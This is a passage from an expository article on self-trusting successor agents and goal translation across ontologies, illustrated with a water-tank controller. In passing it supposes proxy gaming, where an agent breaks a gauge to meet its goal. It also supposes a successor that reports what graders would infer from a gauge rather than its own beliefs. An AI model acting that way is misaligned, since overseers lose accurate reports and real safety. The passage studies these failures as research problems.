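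| 5 | Approves(b) → Safe(b) | Not available: it would need Prov_T(Safe(b)) → Safe(b) | The published obstacle |

Line 4 is what the parent knew when the successor used T. The translation turns "T′ proves that b is safe" into "T proves that b is safe", but not into "b is safe". The parent can therefore trust T′ if it trusts T, but it still has no proof that T is trustworthy.

Milawa's fidelity claim, which only compares a new checker with the original, has the same limit.

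Safe(b) is a Π₁ statement, so assuming consistency is enough, as it was for a Lean proof encoded in HOL. T proves

Cons(T) → ∀b (Approves(b) → Safe(b))

This is also an inference from standard results, so engineers who accept that T is consistent can accept the successor. For a guarantee of halting, they would again have to assume 1-consistency.

### When the successor's system is stronger

A self-improving agent may want its successor to prove more than it can itself. Suppose T′ contains all of T and also proves Cons(T). The simplest example is T with Cons(T) as an extra axiom. The parent might hope to show that T′ is at least as safe as T, in the sense that if T is consistent, so is T′. It can't, if T′ is consistent:

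1. Suppose T proves Cons(T) → Cons(T′).
2. T′ contains T, so T′ proves this too.
3. T′ also proves Cons(T), and therefore Cons(T′).
4. By Gödel's second theorem, T′ is inconsistent.

Logicians routinely use this argument to compare the strength of theories. Applied to the table, it implies that the parent can't prove line 2 for any translation that leaves ⊥ unchanged, because that would give it a proof of Cons(T) → Cons(T′). (This application is again an inference.) A parent therefore can't reduce trust in such a successor to trust in itself. It can't prove that the successor's system is consistent, even though the successor can prove that the parent's is.

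The problem does not arise if T′ is a conservative extension of T and T can prove that it is. The successor may then find shorter proofs, but it proves no new statements in T's language.

### Descending systems

The parent could instead build a successor that uses a weaker system. Suppose T₀ = T and each Tₙ₊₁ is Tₙ plus reflection principles for Tₙ. An agent that uses T₁₀ can approve a successor that uses T₉, which can approve one that uses T₈, and so on.

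The chain ends at T₀. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff considered extending the numbering to infinite ordinals, but the chain would still end because any descending sequence of ordinals is finite. Each generation also loses some mathematical ability. One example is the hydra game, in which a player cuts heads off a tree that grows new branches after every cut. Peano arithmetic can prove for each height that the player always wins, but it can't prove the single statement that this holds for all heights. Adding reflection principles for its own proofs makes the general statement provable.

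Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also found an endless chain in which no system is weaker than T. Each system trusts the next one, on a condition:

if n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZF, then whatever Tₙ₊₁ proves is true

For any particular n, a calculation confirms the condition, so Tₙ trusts Tₙ₊₁. But T₀ can't prove the condition for all n at once, which stops it from proving its own consistency. The drawback is that T₀ proves that ZF is inconsistent.

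If ZF is consistent, T₀ has the same flaw as PA + H. One can rely on T₀'s proof that the valve setting stays within bounds, but not on a proof in T₀ that a routine halts.

### Parametric polymorphism

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's draft also presents a construction by Benja Fallenstein, which puts the countdown inside a single system. It adds to T a symbol κ for an unspecified natural number, and an axiom for every formula A:

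κ > 0 → (Prov_κ(A(κ)) → A(κ − 1))

Here Prov_κ means provability in the enlarged system. Parent and successor use the same system. If the successor proves that an action is safe for κ steps, the parent can conclude that it is safe for κ − 1 steps, provided κ is not zero.

Adding the axiom to a sound system does not make the system inconsistent. When κ = 0, the axiom requires nothing, so the natural numbers with κ = 0 are a model. If they are a model with κ = n, then everything the system proves about κ is true of n. That is all the axiom requires when κ = n + 1, so the natural numbers are a model with that value too. By induction, κ can be any natural number, and people outside the system can conclude that the design is safe for as many steps as they like.

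The agent can never prove that κ is above zero, because there is a model in which it isn't. It is also unclear what κ would mean to an agent that reasons about a valve. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff present both this system and the endless chain as demonstrations that the obstacle has technical solutions, not as designs for a real agent's beliefs. Fallenstein and Kumar's model polymorphism adapts the idea to HOL.

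A sound translation would let the successor use a different system here as well. If the parent's system proves that every theorem of T′, once translated, is also a theorem of the parent's system, then the axiom for κ supplies the step missing from the table, using up one unit as usual. This extension is an inference, and it does not cover a T′ that proves the parent's system consistent.

### Weaver's assertibility

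Weaver changes what the agent has to prove before it acts. Alongside provability, Weaver's system has a predicate Assert(A), which means that A has a perfect rational justification. The system includes these principles:

- Capture: A → Assert(A).
- A conjunction is assertible exactly when both parts are, and a disjunction exactly when at least one part is.
- "For all n, A(n)" is assertible exactly when A(n) is assertible for every n.
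- If A → B is assertible and A is assertible, so is B.

A further axiom states that all the other axioms are assertible. The system then proves that each of its theorems is assertible, by going through a proof line by line. It also proves that its own consistency is assertible.

Applied to the valve, this solves the problem of the general statement. The parent knew that T proves Approves(b) → Safe(b) for every b. If T is now Weaver's system, each of these statements is assertible, so their generalisation is too:

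Assert(∀b (Approves(b) → Safe(b)))

The designers can program the parent to act on Assert(A) as it would on A. Weaver proves that this is safe if the underlying arithmetic is sound, because the system then never proves Assert(A), Assert(Assert(A)), and so on, for a false arithmetical statement A.

The system can't include the principle Assert(A) → A. Let M be a sentence equivalent to "M is not assertible".

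1. If M is true, then by capture it is assertible. But M states that it is not, so M is false.
2. With Assert(M) → M, it follows from step 1 that M is not assertible.
3. That is what M states, so M is true, which contradicts step 1.

Weaver also has to give up the rule that every statement is either assertible or not, because that rule would make 0 = 1 assertible. Weaver argues that the axioms make the notion of a perfect justification precise enough to reason with, although some people may find it too vague for a machine to act on. The parent still never proves that the successor's actions are safe, only that their safety is assertible. The proof that the parent may act on this result assumes that the arithmetic is sound, so the designers have to supply this step because the parent can't.

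### Löb-safe logics

Philosophers and game theorists often describe what an agent knows with a modal logic, in which K(A) means "the agent knows A". The most common one, S5, includes the principle K(A) → A, meaning that whatever the agent knows is true. It also implies that an agent who knows something knows that it knows it. Ahrenbach points out that if the agent can also reason about self-referential sentences such as L, the proof of Löb's theorem still works with K in place of provability. The logic then implies that the agent knows every statement, including false ones.

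The standard logic of belief, KD45, has a similar problem. It includes the principle that an agent never believes a contradiction. The agent therefore believes "if I believe a contradiction, then it is true", since the "if" part is always false. By Löb's theorem, the agent believes a contradiction.

Ahrenbach's remedy is to weaken the axioms, which gives two systems called Reasonable and Supported Löb-Safe Epistemic Doxastic logic. Giving up K(A) → A would work in principle, but Ahrenbach says this would go against the whole history of Western philosophical thought and need a robust defence.

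It is easier to choose different axioms for a logic that describes belief than for an agent that acts on formal proofs. If T contains enough arithmetic, Löb's three conditions are facts about provability in T, so the designers can't remove them. A Löb-safe logic could still describe such an agent's beliefs if the agent believed less than T proves, but someone would then have to specify which proofs it may act on.

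### Degrees of belief

Löb's theorem concerns exact statements of the form "if this is provable, it is true". In 2013 Stuart Armstrong observed that it does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. The same year, Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky and colleagues proposed a principle of probabilistic reflection. Let P(A) be the probability that a system assigns to A. For all fractions p and q, the principle requires:

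if p < P(A) < q, then P("p < P(A) < q") = 1

The system is certain of its own probabilities to any finite precision, but need not be certain of their exact values. This uncertainty avoids the liar paradox. A sentence that states "my probability is below one half" can have a probability of exactly one half, because the system is never certain whether that probability is below one half. However, no program can compute such probabilities.

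Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, is computable in principle. It treats probabilities as prices in a market where traders bet on mathematical statements, and it adjusts them so that no efficient trader can make unlimited profits at bounded risk. In the limit, a logical inductor trusts its future probabilities, in the sense that if it learns only that it will later assign probability p to a statement, it tends to assign p now. Because this holds only in the limit, the inductor can still be badly wrong any finite number of times, and it may not get another chance after one wrong decision about a successor.

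Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) build on this work in *Understanding Trust* but define trust differently. They say an agent trusts its later self if it would not prefer to modify that self. Their agents maximise expected utility using updateless decision theory, Wei Dai's proposal that an agent choose the action it would have wanted to commit to in advance.

Suppose the agent considers rewiring itself to force a particular later action:

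1. Forcing the action is worth the same as acting normally now and happening to take that action later. (This assumes that the world does not punish or reward the rewiring itself.)
2. That is worth no more than the best combination of a present and a later action.
3. The agent expects its later self to choose the later half of that combination without being forced.

So the agent has no reason to modify itself. The argument is consistent with the Vingean principle because the agent knows how its later self will make choices without knowing the choices themselves.

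Step 3 needs strong assumptions. Demski and colleagues compare one of them to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is. The theorem also allows each modification to change only one response to one observation, so it does not cover a successor with a new reasoning system. Demski and colleagues consider logical induction a starting point for more realistic theorems, but a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost arbitrary. This is a problem for a theory that relies on what an agent would have committed to at the start.

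An unsigned, undated manuscript, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, tries to relax the chess-move assumption. It argues that errors in the agent's estimates add to the final error without compounding, and that under further conditions their average shrinks to zero as the agent learns. But the agent and its later self must share one inductor. The manuscript leaves open what happens when a successor runs its own inductor, which is the probabilistic version of the problem with T and T′.

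### Proving that there will be a proof

In *Working through a small tiling result* (2025), James Payor keeps the agent's logic unchanged and requires a weaker guarantee from it. Payor's example is a program that must accept chocolate and approve only successors that do the same. In the valve example, an agent would naturally count as good if it and every later agent in any chain of approved successors keep the setting within bounds. An agent that approves successors it can prove good in this sense can't approve itself, because of the Löbian obstacle.

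Payor redefines "good". An agent X is now good if it keeps the setting within bounds and, for every successor Y,

X approves Y → Prov_T(Y is good)

The definition refers to itself, but only inside "Prov_T", so one can construct it the same way as L. An agent trivially satisfies the definition if it keeps the setting within bounds and approves exactly those successors that T proves good. T therefore proves that this agent is good, so the agent approves a copy of itself.

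A translation may also let a parent approve a successor. Suppose the successor approves whatever T′ proves good, and T proves that the translation from T′ is sound and preserves the meaning of "good". Then everything the successor approves is provably good in T, as the definition requires, so the parent can approve the successor. Payor's test requires only this reduction from T′ to T. This is an inference from Payor's result, and it applies only when T can prove the translation sound.

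However, the parent has proved only that every approval will come with a proof, not that the chain stays within bounds. To conclude that the valve is safe, someone has to assume at every link in the chain that what T proves is true. Payor also calls the method brittle. For example, the parent rejects a successor that approves Y after proving that a proof of Y's goodness exists, because accepting it would require assuming within T that what T proves about provability is true.

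### The Gödel machine and other update gates

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, proposed in 2003, is a design for a program that can rewrite any part of itself, including the part that searches for proofs. It starts with axioms about its hardware, its own code, its environment and its goals. It makes a change once it proves that doing so now would be more useful than continuing to search for other changes.

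Some rewrites are easy to justify, such as a faster routine that gives the same answers. A new proof searcher is harder to justify because its value depends on the changes it will later approve. The machine has to show that acting on the new searcher's proofs will be useful, without knowing what those proofs are. A general argument that they will be true runs into the problem in line 2 again. Schmidhuber accepts that the machine must ignore any improvement whose value it can't prove. It might then make only safe, modest changes, or none.

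A gate is a program that always halts and either accepts or rejects a proposed update. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that no gate, whether or not it uses proofs, can accept exactly the updates that are improvements. Suppose the current program outputs 0, and outputting 1 would be better. A proposed update can run a copy of the gate on itself, then output 0 if the gate accepts and 1 if it rejects. The gate therefore either accepts an update that is not an improvement or rejects one that is. Adding randomness doesn't help if the gate has to be right at least two thirds of the time.

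A gate can succeed if it uses a computable score, such as performance within a time limit, and has a finite list of proposals. But Moser and colleagues also construct a series of updates in which this score rises each time while true performance falls.

A gate that demands proofs avoids the impossibility result by rejecting some improvements. If T is sound, the gate never accepts a bad update, but Löb's theorem implies that T can't prove this general fact. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that this obstacle rules out fully certifying a successor, and settles for approximate trust over a limited period. That overstates the theorem. A parent can still certify a successor if it can itself prove that the successor's possible actions are safe. If it explicitly assumes that T is consistent, it can also certify any successor that passes line 4.

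### Do AI systems act on proofs?

One objection to this research is that AI systems do not choose their actions by proving theorems. Language models act on learned patterns, and developers approve a new model after testing it. Many safe changes also cannot feasibly be proved safe, so an agent that required such a proof would do very little.

Researchers who work on tiling reply that proof is a simple model of abstract trust. The parent knows how the successor reasons but not what it will conclude, and must decide whether that kind of reasoning leads to good actions. A company that lets one model help train the next faces the same question with weaker evidence. Even if each of 1,000 handovers independently has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of going wrong, the chance that at least one does is about 63%. Some argue that only formal proof could provide enough confidence for a very long chain.

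The reply is a good reason to study abstract trust, but it does not show that Löb's theorem limits ordinary AI systems. The theorem depends on exact implications about provability, and Armstrong's observation suggests that it may not apply to agents with probabilistic beliefs. Demski and colleagues themselves say that tiling theorems are far from yielding practical advice.

Developers can also avoid much of the problem by keeping one part of the system fixed, such as an update mechanism that no update may change. Here, that part could be a small checker that approves each valve movement only after checking a proof in T.

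## Restating a goal when the successor's concepts differ

A fixed checker can enforce the valve's bound on any successor, because the setting is a number that the controller sends to the valve. But suppose the engineers chose the limit of 100 because a wider opening could overfill a tank. Then their real goal is to keep the tank from ever overflowing, even if the successor also controls pumps and drains that the old routine did not.

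The parent can state this goal because its model of the plant has a variable for the water level. The successor may have learned its own model from sensor data. That model has thousands of internal numbers, and nobody has identified any of them as the water level. In the earlier comparison of T and T′, the successor had its own formula for safety, and the parent could prove that it matched, but here there is no such formula. A way around the Löbian obstacle would not help, because the parent still wouldn't know which of the successor's conclusions were about the tank.

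### Carrying a goal between two models

An agent's ontology is the set of objects and properties it uses to describe the world and state its goals. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) considers an agent that adopts a new ontology in which its old goal is no longer well defined. For example, an agent that knows classical physics might have the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, where temperature is defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to a quantum model, that model may not include atoms.

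Defining the goal by sensor readings would avoid the crisis, because the sensors stay the same, but readings are only a proxy for what the designers want. An agent whose goal was "the gauge never shows full" could achieve it by breaking the gauge. The alternative is to translate the goal itself.

The paper's method applies to models with finitely many hidden states. At each step the agent acts, the model moves to a new state, and the sensors show a symbol that depends on that state. For each action x, a matrix Pˣ gives the probabilities of moving between states. A matrix A gives the probability of each sensor symbol in each state. The subscripts 0 and 1 mark the old and new models.

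A program then looks for two maps, φ from new states to old ones and ψ from old states to new ones. Each map may spread a state over several others. A good pair lets either model stand in for the other:

- To predict the effect of an action in the new model, one can translate the state with φ, apply the action in the old model and translate back with ψ. The result should match the new model's own prediction, so ψP₀ˣφ should be close to P₁ˣ.
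- The translated state should produce the same sensor symbols, so A₀φ should be close to A₁.
- Both conditions should also hold with the models exchanged.

The program measures each mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions agree, and minimises the total. If U gives the value of each old state, the value of a new state is the average of U over the old states that φ assigns to it.

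The worked example is a corridor. The agent believes that it has four squares and wants to stand at the right end. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. The best map that the program found was:

| New square | Old square |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 with probability 0.503, 3 with probability 0.496 |
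| 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 |

The old goal assigns 1 to square 4 and 0 to the others. The translated goal therefore assigns 1 to new square 5 and 0 to the rest, so the agent still goes to the right end.

The maps are less convincing in the middle of the corridor. Suppose the agent stands on new square 3 and moves right, which takes it to square 4. The prediction by way of the old model goes as follows:

1. φ places the agent on old square 2 or 3, with about equal probability.
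2. Moving right takes it to old square 3 or 4.
3. ψ sends old square 4 to new square 5. It sends old square 3 to new square 4 with probability 0.715 and to new square 3 with probability 0.283.

The result is square 5 with probability 0.50, square 4 (the correct square) with probability 0.36, and square 3 with probability 0.14. No pair of maps could be perfect, because three moves from the left end reach the right end in the old corridor but not in the new one.

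Other goals become ambiguous in the longer corridor. If the agent had wanted to stand on the third of the four squares, the same map would give new square 4 a value of 1 and new square 3 a value of 0.496. The old third square was both two steps from the left end and one step from the right end. New square 3 meets only the first condition and new square 4 only the second, and the old goal doesn't determine which condition matters. Even for the original goal, de Blanc allows that the agent might stop one step short of the right end, since the corridor is longer than expected.

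The search adds some arbitrariness because it starts from random values and found several local optima. The map above is the best of ten runs, and an agent that settled on a different optimum could end up with a different goal. The measure of mismatch is also ad hoc, by the paper's own account.

Sometimes the structure of the models can't determine the goal. Suppose a pipe contains a sealed inner valve that no action moves and no sensor detects. Swapping "open" and "closed" leaves every prediction unchanged, so a map that swaps them scores as well as one that doesn't. The two valve theories that were synonymous but contradicted each other had the same problem.

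A verified guarantee about the old model may not be a theorem in the new one. For example, "The agent is not on old square 2" is either true or false in the old model, but when the agent is on new square 3, the statement has only a probability of being true.

### The diamond maximiser

Arbital, an online encyclopedia that covered AI alignment, explains the problem with a simpler-looking goal. Its article *Ontology identification problem* imagines an agent with unlimited computing power that should turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond, measured by the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. But the programmers may not know what carbon atoms ultimately consist of, and even if they do, they may not know where to find them in the agent's model.

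Suppose the agent considers every program, up to some length and running time, that could predict its sensor data, such as the images from its webcam. A program like this may contain a detailed model of the world, but there is no general rule for locating the diamonds in it.

The programmers could instead allow only models made of classical atoms, in which counting carbon is easy. But once the agent sees the results of quantum experiments, the simplest classical model that fits them is an enormous computer, built from classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and controls the agent's webcam. The agent would then try to make diamonds in the imagined world outside the simulation, because its goal in effect covers only carbon that has no smaller parts.

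A practical agent would probably face the problem long before it discovered new physics. It might model an aeroplane as a set of wings for one task and as atoms for another, and it could at any time find a more efficient way to represent diamonds.

New concepts can also force a decision that the old goal never required. Once the agent knows about neutrons, it can tell carbon-14 from ordinary carbon. The two form the same bonds, but carbon-14 is heavier. The agent can't settle from physics whether carbon-14 should count as carbon, because that depends on what the programmers wanted diamonds for.

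Arbital suggests restricting the agent to models written in a causal language that people know how to search. A program could then search these models for the structure of diamonds, or for whatever causes pictures of diamonds. The agent could also ask its programmers about unclear cases, but it would first have to identify its programmers in the new model.

A commenter on the page objects that the difficulty comes from the toy example. The commenter argues that an agent that learned from perception what a programmer is could use the same method again after a change in its physics, and that hand-written definitions in a fixed ontology would not have worked anyway. This is a good objection when developers train a system on examples instead of writing its goal as a formula, but relearning a concept doesn't guarantee that it matches the old one.

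### Rescuing a utility function

Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* proposes a default rule for such cases. If X turns out to consist of Y, the agent should value Y as it valued X. Suppose people valued warmth for its own sake and then learned that heat is the disordered motion of particles. They should go on valuing warmth rather than conclude that heat doesn't exist.

The rule is a recommendation about values, and logic doesn't require anybody to adopt it, since a person who stopped caring about warmth would be just as consistent. The rule also leaves some cases open. If people had valued the "heat" of a fireplace and of a chilli pepper as one thing, they would have to decide whether both still counted. If they had a theory that the valuable thing was caloric, a fluid that scientists once believed to carry heat, they could either look for the nearest real substance or abandon the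 theory and return to the feeling of warmth behind it. Arbital favours the second option in this case, but doesn't settle how much of a person's explicit moral theory to preserve when it doesn't rest on a factual mistake.

In the tank example, the rule applies only after someone has found what the water level consists of in the successor's model. The rule doesn't provide a way to find this.

### Natural latents

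A latent variable is a variable that nobody observes directly but that a model uses to explain observations. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when one agent can be sure that its latent variable is a function of another agent's latent variables, whatever those are. Such a function would guarantee that the first agent's concept exists in some form in the other agent's model.

Suppose the tank has one group of sensors on its north side and another on its south side, with readings X₁ and X₂. Parent and successor assign the same probabilities to the readings, but explain them with different latent variables. Let R be the parent's variable "the tank is nearly full", and let M be the successor's variable, or collection of variables. There are two conditions:

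- Mediation: once M is known, X₁ and X₂ are independent. M therefore accounts for everything that the two groups of readings have in common.
- Redundancy: one can work out R from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

If M satisfies mediation and R satisfies redundancy, then M determines R. Intuitively, this holds because both groups carry the information about R, and M contains all the information they share.

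*Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* gives a short proof using entropy. Let H(R | M) be the uncertainty about R, in bits, that remains once M is known. Let I(X₁; X₂ | M) be the information that X₁ and X₂ still give about each other once M is known. In expanded form, the argument is:

1. H(R | M) = I(R; X₁ | M) + H(R | X₁, M), because learning X₁ removes part of the uncertainty and leaves the rest.
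2. I(R; X₁ | M) ≤ I(X₁; X₂ | M) + I(R; X₁ | X₂, M).
3. I(R; X₁ | X₂, M) ≤ H(R | X₂, M), because X₁ can't remove more uncertainty about R than there is.
4. Extra knowledge of M never increases the average uncertainty about R. Hence H(R | M) ≤ I(X₁; X₂ | M) + H(R | X₁) + H(R | X₂).

If the conditions hold exactly, every term on the right is zero, so M determines R. If they hold approximately, the errors just add up.

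Redundancy is also necessary if the parent wants a guarantee for every possible successor. X₁ by itself satisfies mediation, because once X₁ is known, X₂ adds no information about it. A successor could therefore use X₁ as its M, so R must be a function of X₁. By the same argument, R must be a function of X₂. Wentworth and Lorell call a variable that satisfies both conditions a natural latent, and any two natural latents for the same observations determine each other.

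Their standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Any sizeable region of the gas gives nearly the same estimate of the temperature, and distant regions are nearly independent once the temperature is known.

A coin example shows the size of the errors. The coin's bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the coin is flipped in two batches of 1,000. The flips are independent given the bias, so mediation holds exactly. The second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often in the first. By step 4, the bias also leaves at most 0.058 bits of uncertainty about this. The paper's general formula gives 0.12 bits because it counts the larger redundancy error twice.

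Such a bound limits only the average uncertainty, which is weaker than what engineers want from a safety theorem. If M leaves 0.12 bits of uncertainty about whether the tank is nearly full, it might settle the question 88% of the time and leave a 50-50 guess the other 12%. The successor would then be wrong 6% of the time, and the bound doesn't rule out that these are the dangerous cases.

### When the conditions fail

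Many systems have no useful natural latent. An exact natural latent exists only if X₁ and X₂ are independent given some quantity that each determines on its own. If only the north sensors detect a crack in the tank, a successor can explain everything the two sensor groups have in common without representing the crack.

The theorem also assumes that both agents make the same predictions. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* examines what happens when the predictions agree only approximately. Suppose the successor gives some unusual hypothesis a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰. This barely affects its predictions at first, but 50 bits of evidence would make the hypothesis about as likely as the alternative, and it may have entirely different natural latents. A reply in the comments on *Natural Latents* acknowledges that the theorem has no general tolerance for such disagreement. Another comment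 says that people often care about things that ordinary sensors don't determine, which is a harder problem to fix through engineering.

The redundancy requirement also excludes some familiar concepts, such as the exact bias of a coin, which no finite number of flips determines. A weaker definition, the stochastic natural latent, requires only that each of the two groups of observations give nearly as much information about the variable as both together. In 2025, Wentworth and Lorell thought they had proved a link between the two definitions, but they withdrew their proof, *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, because a step was invalid.

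In *Redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic*, Lorell (2026) proved in Lean, with the help of language models, that if a stochastic natural latent has total error ε, a deterministic one exists with total error at most 1,771 × ε. Contributors soon reduced the constant to 96, and others showed that it can't go below 1.948. Lorell published no readable version of the proof. A commenter who had independently formalised the statement connected Lorell's proof to that formalisation and checked the result with Comparator, so the statement doesn't depend on trusting an AI system.

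The constant matters in practice because, with a factor of 96, an error of 0.01 bits may grow to 0.96 bits, which is almost complete ignorance about a yes-or-no question.

Even where everything works, the theorem only shows that a function from M to R exists. Somebody still has to find it.

### Causal abstraction

Natural latents concern prediction, but a controller also has to know what its actions will do. Causal abstraction, which Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern defined in an influential 2019 paper, tests whether a coarse model gets this right. One chooses a map α from the states of the fine model to those of the coarse model, and matches each intervention i on the fine model with an intervention j on the coarse one. The coarse model passes if, for every such pair,

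α(result of i in the fine model) = result of j in the coarse model

Suppose the parent's model has one opening for the valve, v, while the successor's has two plates with openings a and b. If the plates sit side by side, the flow depends on a + b, so v can be the average of a and b. If one plate sits behind the other, the narrower opening limits the flow, so v can be the smaller of a and b. It can't be the average in this case, because setting both openings to 50 lets water through and setting them to 100 and 0 doesn't, even though both settings average 50.

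If the plates have always moved together, the average opening has always equaled the smaller one, so past data can't distinguish these definitions. To tell them apart, someone has to move the plates separately or know how they work.

Atticus Geiger and colleagues adapted the test to neural networks in 2021. Researchers run a network on two inputs, copy part of its internal activity from one run into the other, and check whether the output changes as the coarse model predicts. The result depends on which maps they allow. In 2025, Denis Sutter and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, a sufficiently complicated map can match any network to any algorithm. They found perfect matches even for networks with random weights that couldn't do the task. So a match is good evidence that a network implements an algorithm only if the map is simple.

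### What a learned concept lacks

Proof assistants avoid this freedom because an alignment starts from equations that characterise the old concept, as the two equations for addition do.

The engineers could write similar equations for the water level h:

- When the tank is empty, h = 0.
- At each step, h increases by (inflow − outflow) / area.

Given both equations, the flows determine the level at every step. Without the first, h + 5 would fit as well as h. The parent could use these equations to align its variable with one in another hand-written model. But a learned representation has no definition from which to prove the equations, so the engineers can only check whether some function of the network's activity satisfies them in the cases they test.

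Developers could instead train the successor to answer questions about the tank. In 2021, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu called this problem eliciting latent knowledge: training an AI system to report what it believes about things its developers can't observe. Suppose people grade the answers by looking at a gauge that works throughout training. The successor might learn to report its own beliefs about the water, or it might learn to predict what somebody reading the gauge would say. Both policies would get perfect grades in training, but their answers could differ if the gauge later stuck.

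Friedl, Ward and colleagues prove a general version in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026). Suppose the graders make no mistakes in training but would make some in other circumstances. If the training method depends only on behaviour and has no preference among agents that perform optimally in training, it may produce an agent that simulates the graders. If the graders make mistakes in training and the agent can learn to predict those mistakes, every optimal agent simulates the graders.

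The theorem doesn't show how often this would happen, and it doesn't cover methods that examine a network's internal activity. It also assumes that the developers and the agent share variables. Friedl and colleagues point out that without this assumption, it is unclear what would count as an honest answer about a variable missing from the agent's model.

One way to obtain a definition is to turn part of what a network has learned into ordinary code and verify the code. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) compares this to a physicist who could write down an algorithm for steering a rocket but not the one they use to recognise their mother. The water level can probably be written down as code, but a concept such as "harm to a person" may not be.

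### Evidence from separately trained networks

If different networks tend to learn the same concepts, translation should be easier than the worst case suggests. Wentworth and Lorell argue that this already happens to a large extent. They point out that babies learn words from a handful of examples, that researchers find representations of human concepts in neural networks, and that developers can merge separately trained models. They expect natural latents in particular to recur, because a system with limited capacity benefits from storing only what connects one set of observations to another.

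In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, that neural networks are converging on a common statistical model of reality. They compared which pictures a vision model treats as similar with which captions a language model treats as similar, and found that the two agreed more closely when the language model was more capable. In 2025, Rishi Jha and colleagues translated text representations from one model to another without any matched examples, which would be very hard if the models organised language in unrelated ways.

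However, the agreement Huh and colleagues measured reached only about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. Fabian Gröger and colleagues reported in 2026 that larger networks can score higher on such measures for purely statistical reasons. After they corrected for this, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared, although networks still tended to represent the same items as close neighbours.

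The tools for finding concepts are also unstable. Sparse autoencoders break a network's activity into features that people can often interpret. When Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained them several times on the same language model from different random starting points, only about 30% of the features in one large autoencoder recurred.

*An ontology of representations* disputes the idea that reality has one natural set of concepts for every capable system to find. Even deriving thermodynamics from the motion of particles requires choosing which details to ignore, and different observers could choose differently.

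The evidence supports using shared structure to look for a water-level variable in the successor. It is much too weak to replace a proof of the match, because these measures average over many items, and a guarantee may depend on one rare concept.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Another approach is to leave the successor's concepts alone and judge its actions in a model that people understand. Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a family of systems with three parts:

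- A world model describes how the AI system's actions affect its environment.
- A safety specification states which outcomes are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee may be a proof or a bound on the probability of failure.

For the tank, the world model would describe the valve, pumps and drains, and the specification would require the water to stay below the rim. The successor could plan using any concepts, provided the verifier approved each action, so nobody would have to translate "water level" into those concepts.

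The guarantee then depends on the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues say the model should cover every future effect that matters to the specification, though it needn't be complete. Where possible, it should also be conservative, allowing everything that can happen and perhaps more. If the inflow is actually between 2 and 4 litres per second, the model might allow anything from 0 to 6. A proof that the tank never overflows under the wider range also covers the actual one.

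Conservative ranges don't help with something the model leaves out, such as rainwater leaking into the tank. Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that people are unlikely to get models of the physical world detailed and accurate enough for strong guarantees about the risks that matter most. This objection is much more serious for a system that acts in society than for one that controls a tank, because engineers can describe the tank's physics well. Probabilistic guarantees require less certainty, but the probabilities still come from the model.

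Learning the world model from data could extend the approach to more complicated environments, but it again raises the question of what the model's variables mean. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026) reviews 163 works and concludes that accurate prediction alone doesn't show that a world model is safe to use. Errors can also enter through memory, planning or later updates, and lead to unsafe decisions.

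In 2026, guaranteed safe AI is still mainly a research programme. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has funded work on it through the Safeguarded AI programme. In 2025, *The Singapore Consensus* described suitable world models as still challenging to construct. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn a predictive model together with a symbolic abstraction of it that a verifier can analyse. It cites existing methods that measure the error of such abstractions, and others that guarantee safe improvements to an agent's behaviour.

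For now, the engineers can do this most convincingly with a hand-written model of the tank. But the verifier then can't use anything the successor knows that the hand-written model can't express. If the successor's own model predicts that a sequence of valve movements will crack the tank, but the engineers' model has no variable for cracks, the verifier will approve the sequence.
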